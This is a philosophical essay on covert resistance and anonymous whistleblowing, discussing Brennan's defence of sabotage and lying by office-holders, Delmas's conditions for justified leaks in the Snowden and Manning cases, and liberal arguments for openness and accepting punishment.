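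Many people also require that defence be proportionate. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd gives the example of someone who insists on tapping you on the shoulder after you have told him not to. He violates your rights, but if killing him were the only way to prevent the tap, you would have to put up with it. Brennan does not decide how strict the requirement is, or even whether there is one.

Finally, the target must be *liable*, meaning he has opened himself to defensive action by doing, or setting out to do, something seriously wrong. A murderer who comes to the door looking for your friends is liable to be deceived about where they are. Liability is harder to assess when the aggressor is sincere. Brennan imagines gunmen who believe, falsely but with justification, that a child carries a virus that will destroy the world. He reports that most philosophers think such innocent aggressors are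 liable to defensive action, but less so than culpable ones.

### Lying and sabotage from inside an institution

In several of Brennan's examples, the defender holds a position in the organisation they oppose. In one, Ann joins a mafia that traffics children, rises to a senior position without committing any crimes, and then gives orders that lead to the mafia's collapse. Brennan thinks people may likewise join an army or a government bureaucracy to sabotage some of its operations.

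Brennan thinks office-holders may also subvert their own duties. In *When Nonviolence Isn't Enough*, an article for Reason, he writes that police officers should refuse to enforce unjust laws or, "better yet", agree to enforce them and then not do it. He extends this to judges. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *When All Else Fails for Christmas*, he grants that the Supreme Court may have read the law correctly in *Dred Scott*, the 1857 case in which it ruled against an enslaved man suing for his freedom. He thinks it would still have been permissible for the judges to lie and say the Constitution favoured Scott.

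An obvious objection is that these people promised to do their jobs. Brennan answers in Reason that if he promised to obey his co-author in return for a salary, and the co-author told him to hack the neighbours' emails, the promise would not make the hacking right. The example shows that an employee need not carry out a wrongful order. It does not yet show that she may keep her salary and pretend to carry it out, since she could refuse openly or resign.

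Brennan needs the necessity condition to reach that conclusion. In another of his cases, a superhero refuses an order to destroy a village, and attacks her leader only after he says he will get a colleague to do it. Pretending to obey likewise seems easiest to defend when an open refusal would merely put someone more compliant in the job.

Unlike the liberal account, the theory seems to suit sabotage better than anonymous disclosure, because sabotage can stop a wrong directly. Brennan counts some of Snowden's and Chelsea Manning's disclosures as justified, but publishing evidence of a surveillance programme does not itself stop the programme. It usually works by informing other people, who may then press for a change of policy.

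### How Brennan differs from Delmas

Delmas argues that people have a duty to resist. William Smith's review essay *The Ethics of (Un)Civil Resistance* (2019), which calls Delmas's and Brennan's books contrasting but complementary, notes that Brennan does not frame resistance as a duty. The difference is smaller than this suggests. According to Sepe, Brennan's last chapter says that people have a general obligation to reduce injustice, with considerable discretion about how and when, and that this obligation becomes definite for someone who is close to the wrong and can resist with little sacrifice. Delmas's duty also leaves people a good deal of choice. An employee is close to what her company does, but she can rarely resist it with little sacrifice.

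They differ more over the purpose of resistance. Delmas defends some acts that rescue people and others that aim to reform society or express a demand for respect. Brennan is concerned only with stopping particular wrongs. In an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2019), he compared this to a woman killing a would-be rapist to stop that rape, not to end the patriarchy. He thinks violence and deceit are less effective at producing lasting social change. An employee who sabotaged a system to prevent a particular disaster could therefore appeal to his theory, but one who did it to frighten the company into a better safety policy could not.

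Delmas and Brennan also give democracy different weight. Delmas wants resisters to respect pluralism and the constitutional system of rights. Brennan thinks democratic approval gives an official no protection when the injustice is severe, though he grants that democracies tend to behave better and offer more peaceful remedies. He is more deferential about lesser matters. If you owe him $3,000 for a car accident and an impartial mediator mistakenly but in good faith awards him $2,700, he thinks he should let the difference go and not hack your bank account for it. He says people often disagree about justice, and a law can be good because it is a compromise they can all accept.

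### From officials to private companies

Brennan begins with private wrongdoers and then argues that officials deserve no better treatment. Someone applying his theory to a company can skip the second step, so they do not have to show that the company resembles a state or answer the argument from political authority. This application is an inference, however, because none of his cases involves a company developing a risky technology.

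Smith objects that Brennan has no independent theory of defensive action and does not say which harms or threats justify it. Smith cannot tell, for instance, whether Brennan thinks compulsory taxation is an unjust threat to property that would justify unlawful tax avoidance. Brennan replies in advance that he only needs to show that the same rules apply to everyone, whatever they are. That is a fair reply in an argument about officials. But when the target is a company, showing that the same rules apply to everyone does not help establish whether defensive action is justified. That depends entirely on the rules Brennan leaves open.

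It also matters that Brennan's private wrongdoers are mostly gangsters and killers, and that Ann usually *knows* what they are doing. Suppose instead that an engineer thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that her company's product will eventually kill many people. She believes that it probably won't, but she could say that exposing people to such a risk is already a severe wrong, like playing Russian roulette with a stranger. Brennan comes closest to this argument when he suggests that people might feel free to shoot down any military drone they see, because drone strikes kill so many civilians. But he is relying on a record of past deaths, which a new technology may not have.

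The harm may also be years away. The kidnapped woman may fight on the first day because she cannot count on a better chance later. An engineer worried about the distant future can usually expect other chances, and regulators, legislators or her colleagues may act in the meantime. Her case for deception or sabotage would be stronger just before an irreversible step.

The number of people involved also matters. The crime boss commands his henchmen, so it is clear whom to stop. Thousands of people may each contribute a little to a company's product, and the company's competitors may be building the same thing, so sabotage might only delay it. Brennan accepts delay as a justification, and would even permit killing terrorists to give their victims an extra billionth of a second of life. But those terrorists are plainly culpable, whereas colleagues who reasonably believe the work is safe are more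 like the gunmen who fear the virus.

Disagreement among informed colleagues causes a different problem. Under Brennan's test, a belief can be reasonable even if other reasonable people doubt it, so the engineer does not need her colleagues to agree. But their belief that the product is safe may pass the same test. Sepe imagines a bystander who attacks a police officer to stop what looks like brutality, and a second bystander who attacks the first to protect the officer. Two engineers could similarly undo each other's work, each reasonably believing that she was protecting the public. Brennan's advice to be cautious and self-critical is good, but it does not require either engineer to stop.

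### Error and trust

Brennan answers the worry that people will misapply his theory by arguing that a moral theory explains what makes acts right, and can be true even if people are bad at using it. Similarly, the equations of physics explain where a baseball lands, though no outfielder could catch one by solving them. He also thinks people are more inclined to obey wrongly than to resist wrongly. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an official-looking director told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, and 65 percent carried on after the person had stopped responding.

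Milgram's result is good evidence that most people defer too much to authority. It gives less reason to think this of the few who are already planning sabotage, since they are not typical. The sympathetic writer at Econlib concedes that people with radically different politics could use the theory to justify horrible things.

Sepe's objection to lying is harder to answer, because it applies even if the liars judge well. He draws on economic models of "cheap talk", in which listeners who know that a speaker may have reason to mislead them stop believing anything the speaker says. He argues that if everyone accepted that good politicians lie to voters, political statements would lose their value. Brennan's published reply to Sepe concentrates on authority and does not address this argument. The argument could also apply to companies, because if conscientious engineers felt free to falsify results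 whenever they thought the public interest required it, managers and regulators would have less reason to believe an engineer who truthfully reported a danger.

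## Anonymous whistleblowing and its conditions

An employee who leaks documents anonymously hides her name, but she need not lie about anything else, and others can often check the documents without trusting her. Sepe's worry about liars therefore applies to her much less than to an engineer who falsifies results. Delmas (2015) argues in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* that leaking state secrets can be justified even in a democracy, and that the leaker may stay anonymous. She treats corporate whistleblowing as a separate subject, so applying her argument to a company's employees is an inference.

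### What is wrong with leaking state secrets?

Delmas limits her argument to countries that are basically democratic. She thinks leaks under a tyranny need no special defence. Criticising the Soviet regime was illegal, but that did not make it wrong for Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn to tell the world about the Gulag. In a democracy, the ban on leaking has some claim to respect, and she asks what a leaker does wrong by ignoring it.

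Many people would say that leaking needs justifying because it breaks a promise, or a duty of the job, to keep secrets, but some leakers have promised nothing. The activists who burgled the FBI office were outsiders, and what they did still seems to need justifying. This is a better reason to look for another explanation than Delmas's reply, which is much like Brennan's, that a promise does not always settle what one ought to do. Even when it doesn't, there can still be something wrong with breaking it.

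Politicians often call leakers disloyal. President Obama denied that Snowden was a patriot, while the philosopher Stephen Nathanson saw no evidence that he had acted from anything but concern for his country. Delmas thinks that whether Snowden was a patriot bears on his motives, not on whether he acted rightly. If one person protested against the war in Afghanistan out of love for her country and another out of contempt for it, it would be odd to condemn only the second. If disloyalty matters, it is because of the harm disloyal people may try to do to a state that deserves to survive.

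Leaks can endanger secret agents, weaken national security and reduce public trust. Delmas replies that leakers can edit documents to protect individuals, and that governments exaggerate the danger to security. US officials said that the Pentagon Papers, the secret documents on the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg leaked, put soldiers at risk, but no evidence of this ever appeared. She agrees that leaks reduce trust, but sees no reason to protect trust that a government has not earned. However, she warns that distrust tends to spread from one agency to others, so a leaker should ask whether the exposure is worth it. The answer may be different for war crimes than for an official's extramarital affair.

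Harm, then, counts against some leaks much more than others. Delmas looks for an objection that applies to leaks of classified information in general, and argues that they are a form of vigilantism. An ordinary vigilante takes over the work of the police. The legal scholar Youngjae Lee argues that traitors and spies do something similar, because they interfere with powers that belong only to the state and so weaken the institutions that protect it. Leakers such as Snowden also take over a state power, that of deciding what to keep secret, but they do it to challenge how the state distributes or uses its power. Delmas calls this "political vigilantism". It is presumptively wrong in a democracy because citizens have decided together who holds which powers, and the leaker overrides that decision on her own.

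Delmas contrasts this case with that of the Chinese artist Ai Weiwei. After the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, the government failed to record the casualties, so he compiled a list of the children who had died and published it on his blog. He too took over a task of the state, but she doesn't consider that presumptively wrong, assuming that the Chinese state has serious deficits of legitimacy.

Eslami (2023), in *Pro Tanto Wrongness and the Case of Whistleblowing*, doubts that whistleblowing is pro tanto wrong. Eslami argues that one could equally call it pro tanto *right*, which would also be a mistake. The dispute affects who bears the burden of justification. Delmas places it on the leaker, but if Eslami is correct, neither the leaker nor her critics start at a disadvantage.

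### Delmas's three conditions

The duty to respect a democracy's division of power can be outweighed, and Delmas offers three conditions for judging when a leak is justified.

- *Subject.* The state is concealing serious wrongdoing, or a programme or policy that the public ought to know about and debate.
- *Act.* The leaker has generally tried lawful ways of making the information public first, unless she has reason to think they would be useless.
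- *Minimising harm.* The leaker takes serious precautions, which include choosing the recipients carefully and editing the material.

She presents these as constraints that apply *other things being equal*. A leaker who fails to meet one of them may still have acted rightly if the leak did enough good, and meeting all of them does not guarantee that a leak is justified. This makes the account harder to apply, but a stricter one would have the odd result that carelessly releasing a single page could make a leak that exposed a massacre unjustified.

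One objection to the subject condition is that voters elected the government partly to decide what should stay secret. Delmas answers that people also judge for themselves whether a law deserves obedience, and that past leaks have mostly exposed things that nearly everyone agrees the public should have known. She even says that the risks from deluded leakers are "next to null" if the other two conditions hold, which is too optimistic. A leaker who has complained to her superiors and carefully removed every name can still be wrong about whether the matter should be public. The evidence from past leaks may also be skewed, because people tend to remember the ones that turned out to be important.

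Bellaby (2017), in *The ethics of whistleblowing*, similarly objects that Delmas gives no way of distinguishing what a democratic public needs to know from what the state may keep secret, so her condition leads towards full transparency. He would ask instead whether the secret practice is harming people.

### Snowden and Manning

Delmas applies the conditions to Snowden and Chelsea Manning. Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave more than 750,000 documents to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked material, and was sentenced to 35 years in prison.

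Delmas thinks Manning's and Snowden's leaks both had suitable subjects. Manning's included a video of an American helicopter attacking unarmed civilians in Baghdad, and diplomatic cables showing that the US routinely failed to investigate the abuse of prisoners by Iraqi forces. They also included a count of the dead in Iraq and Afghanistan, which was not wrong to keep but which the White House had denied having. The case for Snowden's leak depends more on the public's need for debate, because federal judges disagreed about whether the surveillance was legal. Delmas thinks this case does not require showing that the surveillance was illegal, since the public ought to have known about the programme either way.

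Manning has some claim to have tried lawful means. She learned that the Iraqi police were holding fifteen people for printing literature, and a translation showed that it described corruption in the prime minister's cabinet. She told a superior, who told her to "drop it". She then tried and failed to contact the *New York Times* before she turned to WikiLeaks. Delmas takes this as a sign of good faith, but it is rather thin evidence because the complaint was about one incident and the leak covered two wars and a great deal of diplomacy.

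Snowden made no internal complaint and left the country. Delmas excuses him because four employees of the National Security Agency (NSA) had used lawful channels before him and suffered for it. One of them, Thomas Drake, complained to his superiors, two inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees, and four years later gave unclassified documents to a newspaper. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act but dropped those charges just before the trial, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. After that, Snowden had good reason to expect the authorities to arrest him before he could warn the public.

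Delmas thinks Snowden handled the documents very well. He could have published them himself, but he gave them to experienced journalists, who edited them with care. She is more critical of Manning. WikiLeaks was a reasonable choice, since it had already exposed abuses at Guantánamo, but it published the documents unedited. Prosecutors said that the cables identified people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence, and that some of them now risked violence or prison in their own countries. Delmas concludes that Manning and WikiLeaks should have sorted and edited the cables first. She says this failure weakens the moral case for the leak but does not necessarily defeat it, because public debate gained so much. Someone who gave more weight to the informants' safety could accept all three conditions and still condemn the leak.

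### Harm, intent and the public interest

Bellaby also defends Snowden, but he reasons from a duty to protect other people. An intelligence agency may keep secrets because it protects the political community, so when it does unjustified harm, insiders who know about the harm have a duty to reveal it. The harm of the agency's practice and the good that exposure would do must outweigh the damage from the leak and the benefits of continued secrecy. The insider must also choose the right audience. She does not have to follow a fixed order that starts with her manager, but she should not go straight to the widest audience just because it is quicker.

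Bellaby argues that mass surveillance violated the privacy of people who had done nothing to make themselves targets, and that nobody has fully substantiated the alleged damage from the leak. One NSA director called the damage irreversible, while a later one remarked that the sky was not falling. Bellaby considers the public the right audience because the president, a congressional committee and a special court had already approved the surveillance. If the NSA had misused its powers in only a few cases, he would have favoured an internal report.

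If the surveillance turned out to have been justified, Delmas could still say that the public should have had the debate, but Bellaby would lose most of his reason for supporting the leak. His account is stricter about when a leak is justified, but it asks more of people who know of serious harm. He thinks that the CIA officials who ran the agency's torture programme, and the politicians who failed to look into it, deserve blame for not blowing the whistle.

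Kumar and Santoro (2017), in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, focus more on the whistleblower's message and motive. They argue that a disclosure must be informative for its audience, contain nothing the whistleblower knows to be false, and rest on adequate evidence. It must also serve the public interest, for example by revealing an injustice, or a violation of civil or political rights, that some members of the community do not know they are suffering. The whistleblower must also have the right kind of intent. Since others cannot observe her intent directly, they propose a "harm test", which she passes if she expects the disclosure to harm her more than it benefits her. She may also have selfish or vengeful motives, as long as she still expects to be worse off overall.

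Kumar and Santoro admit that passing the test is not enough to justify a disclosure, and that a leaker who fails it may still serve the public. The test also fits anonymous leakers badly. The better a leaker hides, the less she risks, so one with nothing to gain and almost no chance of discovery would barely pass, although nobody would call her selfish. The public can also hardly apply the test without knowing who the leaker is and what interests she has. Their evidence requirements are more useful here because others can check whether a disclosure meets them without identifying the leaker.

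### The case for staying anonymous

None of Delmas's three conditions concerns whether leakers identify themselves. She discusses anonymity at the end of her paper, using two American cases. The members of the Citizens Commission to Investigate the FBI, who stole the files that revealed the COINTELPRO programme of spying on dissidents, concealed their identities for 40 years. "Deep Throat", the FBI official who gave the *Washington Post* information about the Watergate scandal, concealed his for more than 30 years.

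Critics of anonymity say that it defeats the purpose of addressing the public, because suspicion of the messenger undermines the message. Delmas thinks this objection applies less to leaks than to some other illegal protests. When someone blocks a road, her willingness to face arrest helps others see that she is making a public appeal. A leaker needs no such help, because whistleblowing is itself the act of alerting people to something. Newspaper readers could learn what the FBI had been doing from the stolen files even if they didn't know who had stolen them.

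Delmas also says that accepting punishment is not the only way to show sincerity, and that Snowden showed his by condemning himself to exile or prison. This argument does not apply to a successful anonymous leaker. Snowden's sacrifice is evidence of his sincerity because it is public, and a leaker who keeps both her secret and her job has made no visible sacrifice.

Her main argument for anonymity is therefore that leakers who are identified may lose their careers and face long prison sentences, and that their families may suffer too. The journalists who worked with Snowden advised him to remain anonymous, and Delmas thinks he would have been justified in doing so. Bellaby cites two surveys of whistleblowers, from 1989 and 1999. In each, 69 percent said they had lost their jobs or had to retire, and in the later one 84 percent reported anxiety or depression. Such surveys presumably miss many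 whistleblowers who were never identified, so they are better evidence of what happens after exposure than of how likely exposure is. According to the National Communication Association's *Whistleblowing, anonymity, and the Norwegian National Lottery*, retaliation against American whistleblowers increased significantly between 1980 and 2010, and the share who wished to remain anonymous rose from 24 to 58 percent.

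Elliston (1982) argued in *Anonymity and whistleblowing* that the objection to anonymity weakens as unfair retaliation becomes more likely. Kumar and Santoro say that an anonymous disclosure is better than silence when those are the only real options, provided that it has good evidence behind it and serves the public interest. Brian Martin, who writes about the suppression of dissent, thinks that whistleblower protection laws often fail and that workers would do better to learn how to leak in the public interest.

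This argument would lose force if society treated leakers better. Delmas herself wants courts to hear a defence based on the public's right to know. In *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing*, Boot denies that such a defence can rest on individual rights and prefers one based on whether the disclosure was justified. Either reform might give some leakers less reason to remain anonymous.

Rocha and Song (2012), in *Pre-emptive Anonymous Whistleblowing*, reach the more demanding conclusion that whistleblowing is a duty more often than people suppose, at least where it could prevent severe harm. They defend reporting wrongdoing anonymously to someone who can act on it, without first telling one's immediate superiors. People usually deny that whistleblowing is a duty because it can ruin the whistleblower, but Rocha and Song argue that this objection applies less often if anonymity removes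 much of the danger. Bellaby's account supports a similar conclusion. He thinks the prospect of serious retaliation can reduce a duty to blow the whistle to a mere right, so a safe way of doing it should restore the duty.

Rocha and Song's proposal also brings out a tension in Delmas's account. Under the act condition, an employee should complain internally before she leaks, and under the argument from retaliation, she may stay anonymous. She often cannot do both, because if she complains to her manager and the same matter then leaks, she will be the first suspect. Delmas could say that a complaint is pointless if it would expose the employee before she can inform the public, which is roughly how Delmas excuses Snowden. That reply works for an employer who would silence her, but not obviously for one who would listen, fix the problem and then quietly ruin her career. Rocha and Song's answer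 seems better in that case, because she can go to a regulator or an ombudsman, who may be able to solve the problem without a public leak.

### Hidden motives

Retaliation explains why a leaker would want to hide, but the people who read the leak have interests too. The political theorist Rahul Sagar argues in his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that leakers should normally identify themselves. He does not oppose leaking. He thinks that Congress and the courts are too weak to expose abuses of secrecy, so a democracy has to rely on unauthorised disclosures, although they should remain illegal. As Aftergood (2014), in *Secrets and Leaks*, a review of the book, reports, Sagar allows officials to break the law if the disclosure:

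- reveals an abuse of public authority;
- rests on clear and convincing evidence;
- poses no disproportionate threat to public safety;
- is as limited as possible in scope and scale;
- is public, so that people know who made it.

Sagar wants leakers to identify themselves because people disagree about what counts as an abuse. A leaker is unelected and may be acting from partisanship or revenge, so he thinks the public must be able to examine her motives. He also fears that steady anonymous leaks encourage conspiracy theories, because nobody can tell which leaks to believe. He makes an exception for gross wrongdoing, such as the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, where society needs the information so badly that the leaker may stay anonymous.

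Forrester (2013), in *When states keep secrets, who decides which ones are worth keeping?*, calls the focus on motive a red herring. She argues that what the whistleblower uncovers is what matters, and that debating whether Snowden is a hero or a narcissist only helps the state change the subject. She adds that if Abu Ghraib sets the standard for gross wrongdoing, Sagar's exception leaves out many things that states wrongly conceal, including the NSA's surveillance. Shafer (2014), in *Live and Let Leak*, also finds Sagar's recommendations too restrictive, as well as impractical.

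Elliston had already given the best argument for Forrester's side: an accusation can be true whatever the accuser's motive, and investigators can verify it from the same sources that she used. The exposure of Valerie Plame supports this view. Senior officials in the Bush administration told journalists that she worked for the CIA to try to discredit her husband, who had found no evidence for one of the administration's claims about Iraq. Their motive was bad, but one can condemn the leak without mentioning that motive, because the leak revealed no wrongdoing and, according to Delmas, put Plame's life in danger.

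A leaker's motive still matters because it can affect what they leave out, and a selection of genuine documents can mislead. An employee with a grudge might release the memo in which a colleague warns of a danger but hold back the one in which he reports having fixed it. A journalist can't discover this from the leaked documents alone, so she has to ask the organisation for its side and look for other sources. If she can do neither, she should say so when she publishes. With these precautions, readers gain fairly little from knowing the leaker's name. The name matters much more when there are no documents and readers have only the leaker's word.

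### Follow-up questions

Investigators usually want to ask a source how she knows something and what else they should look at. The National Communication Association quotes researchers who say that people often find named whistleblowers more credible, partly for this reason, and that they may win more support.

The remedy for the lower credibility of anonymous reports is to let people talk to the source without learning who she is, or to let one trusted person know her identity. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* reports an experiment on the first arrangement. Anonymous whistleblowers seemed less credible than named ones when they could only send a report, but the study found no statistically significant difference when the investigator could write back. This suggests that much of the lost credibility comes from the lack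 of communication after the report rather than from the missing name, though it does not prove that anonymous and named whistleblowers were equally credible when the investigator could write back.

The reporter who met Deep Throat knew who he was, though the public did not, and so could judge whether an official in his position would know such things and go back to him with questions. People who advise whistleblowers call this *confidential* disclosure, as opposed to fully anonymous disclosure. The COINTELPRO burglars had less need to be known to a reporter because they had the FBI's own files. An unknown source who has no documents and cannot be reached again is in a much weaker position than these sources, and a journalist would have good reason not to publish her claims.

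Even a good channel does not help if the people who receive the reports do nothing. In the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committees of publicly traded companies to provide an anonymous channel. According to the University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010), the accounting scholars Jacob Rose and James Hunton studied how threats to reputation affect the investigation of allegations and found that such channels can be ineffective. An employee who suspects that no one will act on her report has some reason to look for a recipient with less to lose.

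### Suspicion of colleagues

The Society of Professional Journalists' *The Whistleblower Project* warns that an employer will search for the source of a leak even when everyone involved tries to protect her. It adds that anonymity can weaken her legal position. To win a reprisal case, an employee must show that her employer knew she had blown the whistle, which is difficult if she hid her identity. Transparency International thinks anonymous whistleblowers should receive full protection if someone later identifies them without their consent, but they have this protection only where the law provides it.

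The search for the leaker may also lead to the wrong person. Delmas does not discuss this risk, although it seems to fall under the duty to minimise harm that she proposes. Leaking documents that can be checked does not prevent it, and may increase it if only a few employees had access to them. A journalist could announce that a particular suspect was not the source, but that would narrow the search for the real one. An employer that punishes an innocent employee is responsible for that, but the leaker could foresee the danger and chose to create it. If a colleague is about to lose his job for what she did, her right to stay anonymous becomes hard to defend, because it rested on how unfair it would be for her to lose her job over the leak, and he never agreed to lose his in her place.

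## Why liberal theorists require openness and acceptance of punishment

A leaker who gives her name at least protects her colleagues from suspicion. Liberal theorists have other reasons for wanting people who break the law on principle to act openly and accept punishment, and they often run these reasons together. But an argument for acting in public isn't always an argument against wearing a mask, and an argument for giving one's name isn't always an argument for going to prison. There are at least five things that openness or punishment might achieve:

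1. Openness makes the act a message to fellow citizens.
2. Bearing a cost shows that the lawbreaker is sincere.
3. Submitting to arrest and punishment shows fidelity to law.
4. Openness respects other citizens as equals who share in public decisions.
5. People can question a lawbreaker they can identify and hold her to account.

A covert act may be able to do some of these things in another way, so it is worth taking them separately.

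### Speaking to the public

Rawls requires publicity mainly because he thinks civil disobedience is meant to persuade the majority that a law is unjust and should be reconsidered, and protesters cannot persuade people who never learn of the protest. Smith (2013), in *Civil Disobedience and Deliberative Democracy*, likewise treats civil disobedience as a way of communicating opposition to a law or policy. He thinks it can be valuable even when nobody has violated a basic right, because it can restart a stalled public debate. Delmas gives the example of La Via Campesina, a farmers' organisation that presses governments to consider the concerns of landless workers and others they would otherwise ignore.

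Edyvane and Kulenovic, in *Disruptive Disobedience*, point out that this argument explains why the act must be visible, but not why the people who did it must identify themselves or wait for the police. Someone can address the majority while wearing a mask. Celikates thinks the mask can even be part of the message, as when a crowd of protesters all wear Guy Fawkes masks.

The argument also doesn't require advance notice, because protesters can communicate their message after the act. Edyvane and Kulenovic cite the philosopher Brian Smart's examples of activists who release laboratory animals or damage military equipment, which they can do only in secret but may publicly acknowledge later. The Boston Tea Party of 1773 was similar. The colonists boarded the ships after dark, many in disguise, but the Sons of Liberty immediately took responsibility and explained their complaint about taxation,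 so Parliament very likely understood the protest.

Delmas's more basic objection is that some lawbreakers, such as doctors who secretly perform illegal abortions, are not trying to send a message. Rawls's argument therefore applies only to people who are trying to persuade the public. Extending it to covert resistance in general requires the further premise that citizens of a democracy ought to use persuasion and not get their way by other means. That premise is a claim about equality and needs its own defence.

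### Showing sincerity

Anyone can claim to have broken the law on principle. If courts were lenient to people who made this claim, ordinary offenders would start making it too, which is why the political theorist Andrew Sabl wants courts to punish what people did without examining their states of mind. Willingly going to jail for a cause is better evidence of conviction than describing one's beliefs, because someone who was pretending would be unlikely to accept jail.

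Rawls says it is not easy to convince others that one's acts are conscientious, "or even to be sure of this before oneself." Facing punishment can help a person test her own motives. Before the desegregation campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, King and his colleagues held workshops in which volunteers repeatedly asked themselves whether they could accept blows without retaliating and endure jail. Presumably some found that they could not. A person who expects never to be caught does not face this test, and she may not notice how much of her motive is resentment of her boss. She could ask herself whether she would still do it under her own name, but it is much easier to accept a prison sentence when she is only imagining it.

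Accepting punishment may show other people that a lawbreaker is sincere, but not that she is right. The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik used a hunger strike to demand better video games, and his willingness to suffer showed only that he badly wanted them. The penalty can also be far greater than is needed to prove sincerity. Delmas describes how an American court in 2006 sentenced members of a campaign against an animal-testing company to between four and six years in prison solely for their online advocacy.

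People who avoid prison may still suffer in other ways, as Snowden did. In her chapter of Schwartzberg's *Protest and Dissent* (2020), Delmas considers the complaint that lawbreakers are free riders who benefit from other people's obedience while excusing themselves. She replies that people who secretly shelter migrants or leak government secrets take serious risks and make sacrifices for others. This answers the charge of selfishness well, though a hidden sacrifice does little to reassure the public.

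### Fidelity to law

Rawls also wants protesters to accept the legal consequences as a sign of fidelity to law. Lai notes, for example, that the leaders of Occupy Central, the 2014 democracy protest in Hong Kong, kept strictly to nonviolence and submitted to arrest as soon as the movement ended.

King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail* seems to support Rawls. King writes that someone who breaks an unjust law and willingly accepts the penalty, to arouse the community's conscience, expresses "the very highest respect for law."

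Delmas thinks theorists have misread this passage. In Schwartzberg's volume, she follows the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that theorists credited civil rights activists with a loyalty to the legal system that the activists did not have. King considered segregation evil and wanted to abolish it. He believed that an unjust law is no law at all, so on Delmas's reading the respect he mentions is for *just* law. He accepted jail partly because it was a "powerful and just weapon" and partly because the activists were outnumbered and outgunned.

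She is probably right that King was not endorsing the legal order of segregated Alabama. But the passage still connects respect for law with accepting the penalty, and that connection may well have reassured an anxious public, whatever the activists privately thought of the state. If that was the main benefit, accepting punishment was a very good tactic for a mass movement that needed allies, but it is harder to show that someone who needs no allies has a duty to accept it.

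Kimberley Brownlee also questions whether civil disobedients must accept punishment. She thinks society has a duty to respect people's deep moral commitments, and that this gives civil disobedients a moral right that normally protects them from punishment, including fines. If the state should not punish them, it seems strange to say that they must accept punishment. She does object when they avoid explaining themselves. Smith also defends a right to civil disobedience, which he bases on the right to take part in politics. He thinks the police should help protesters make their point where possible, for instance by agreeing in advance on how any arrests will happen.

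Neither view gives much support to covert resistance. Brownlee's right belongs to people who are trying to communicate, and the police cannot help with a protest they don't know about. Smith's proposal may even strengthen the case for openness, since protesters have less reason to hide from a state that treats them leniently.

Delmas argues that people may have good reason to evade punishment when the state treats them unfairly, whether through unjust charges, very harsh penalties or an unfair trial. In 1969, the Black Panther leader Bobby Seale kept interrupting his trial to demand a lawyer. The judge had him gagged and shackled, and sentenced him to four years for contempt. It is hard to see why he owed that court respect. Delmas also defends evasion when the work depends on it, as with an underground clinic that would have to close if its doctors gave themselves up. This second reason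 could also apply in a well-governed country, but only to people whose work must continue.

There is also a difference between expressing respect for law and strengthening it. Delmas argues that leaks have strengthened the rule of law by exposing officials who violated it, whatever the leakers thought of the legal system. Scheuerman gives fidelity to law a broader meaning than Rawls does. He thinks people show it by denouncing a government's lapses and by acting in ways that anticipate a more legitimate legal order. An anonymous leaker who exposes official crimes and carefully reveals nothing else could arguably show fidelity in Scheuerman's sense without going to prison. A person whose act nobody discovers may respect the law just as much, but her act does not show others that she does.

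### Respecting other citizens as equals

In a democracy, people have to accept that they will sometimes lose. An American appeals court made this point to antiwar defendants convicted of seizing draft cards, telling them that they had broad opportunities for legal dissent and that the power of the ballot was great. Open civil disobedience is compatible with accepting loss because it usually leaves the decision with the majority. The protester can only make what Peter Singer calls a "plea for reconsideration". Someone who secretly makes a policy unworkable decides the matter herself, without appealing to anybody.

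The most serious liberal argument against covert resistance seems to be that an employee who resists covertly treats her own judgment as worth more than everyone else's. She could do this even if she were conscientious and law-abiding in every other part of her life.

Delmas replies in Schwartzberg's volume that people often break the law because they, or those they are helping, lack an equal say. The British suffragettes smashed shop windows and burned post boxes while the law denied them the vote. Their actions could hardly have shown disrespect for a fair decision procedure, since the procedure excluded them.

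The political theorist Juliet Hooker, writing in the same volume, adds that formal inclusion may not be enough. Speaking to the majority is useful only if it is willing to listen, and members of a dominant group may explain away even straightforward evidence of injustice. She cites people's efforts to find moral failings in unarmed Black children whom the police have harmed. When this happens, openness helps the protester much less than Rawls assumes.

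These replies are persuasive when applied to people who have been shut out of politics and to others who act on their behalf, but they don't obviously help someone who has had a fair hearing and lost.

### The case of secret hacktivism

Edyvane and Kulenovic test the limits of a democratic defence of secrecy. In January 2011, police arrested Aaron Swartz, an internet activist and Harvard fellow, for covertly downloading more than 4.8 million articles from JSTOR, a subscription library of academic journals. In a manifesto three years earlier, he had appealed to the tradition of civil disobedience and urged people with access to such collections to copy and share them with everyone else. He faced up to 35 years in prison and died in 2013 with the case unresolved. Members of the hacker collective Anonymous disrupted PayPal's website after the company refused to serve WikiLeaks, in what Anonymous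 called a "virtual sit-in".

Edyvane and Kulenovic deny that the usual arguments for civil disobedience can defend Swartz or the PayPal attackers. Those arguments rely on openness and on accepting the legal consequences, but Swartz tried to escape when security staff caught him, and the attackers went to great lengths to hide their names.

Rawls excused people who secretly broke the fugitive slave law because the consequences of acting openly would have been too severe. Edyvane and Kulenovic also reject this excuse for Swartz and Anonymous, who could have organised boycotts, demonstrations or sit-ins with little or no legal risk. They think whistleblowers are in a different position, because whistleblowers often face long prison sentences and cannot get the information out without secrecy.

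They propose a separate category, "disruptive disobedience", rather than concluding that Swartz was wrong. It covers people who want to end a practice by making it impossible to enforce. They argue that such disobedience can be justified when the practice excludes citizens from things they need to take part in society as equals, such as education, water or public spaces. In those cases, they accept secrecy if it makes the disruption more effective.

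The argument depends on the political theorist Judith Shklar's distinction between the legal *status* of a citizen and the *standing* of someone whom other people listen to and take seriously. In 1957, Elizabeth Eckford had a legal right to attend Central High School in Little Rock, Arkansas, but a mob of her fellow citizens kept her out. People without standing may be free to wave a placard in the street, but others may dismiss them as a nuisance or punish them for it. Telling them to protest openly assumes that they already have standing.

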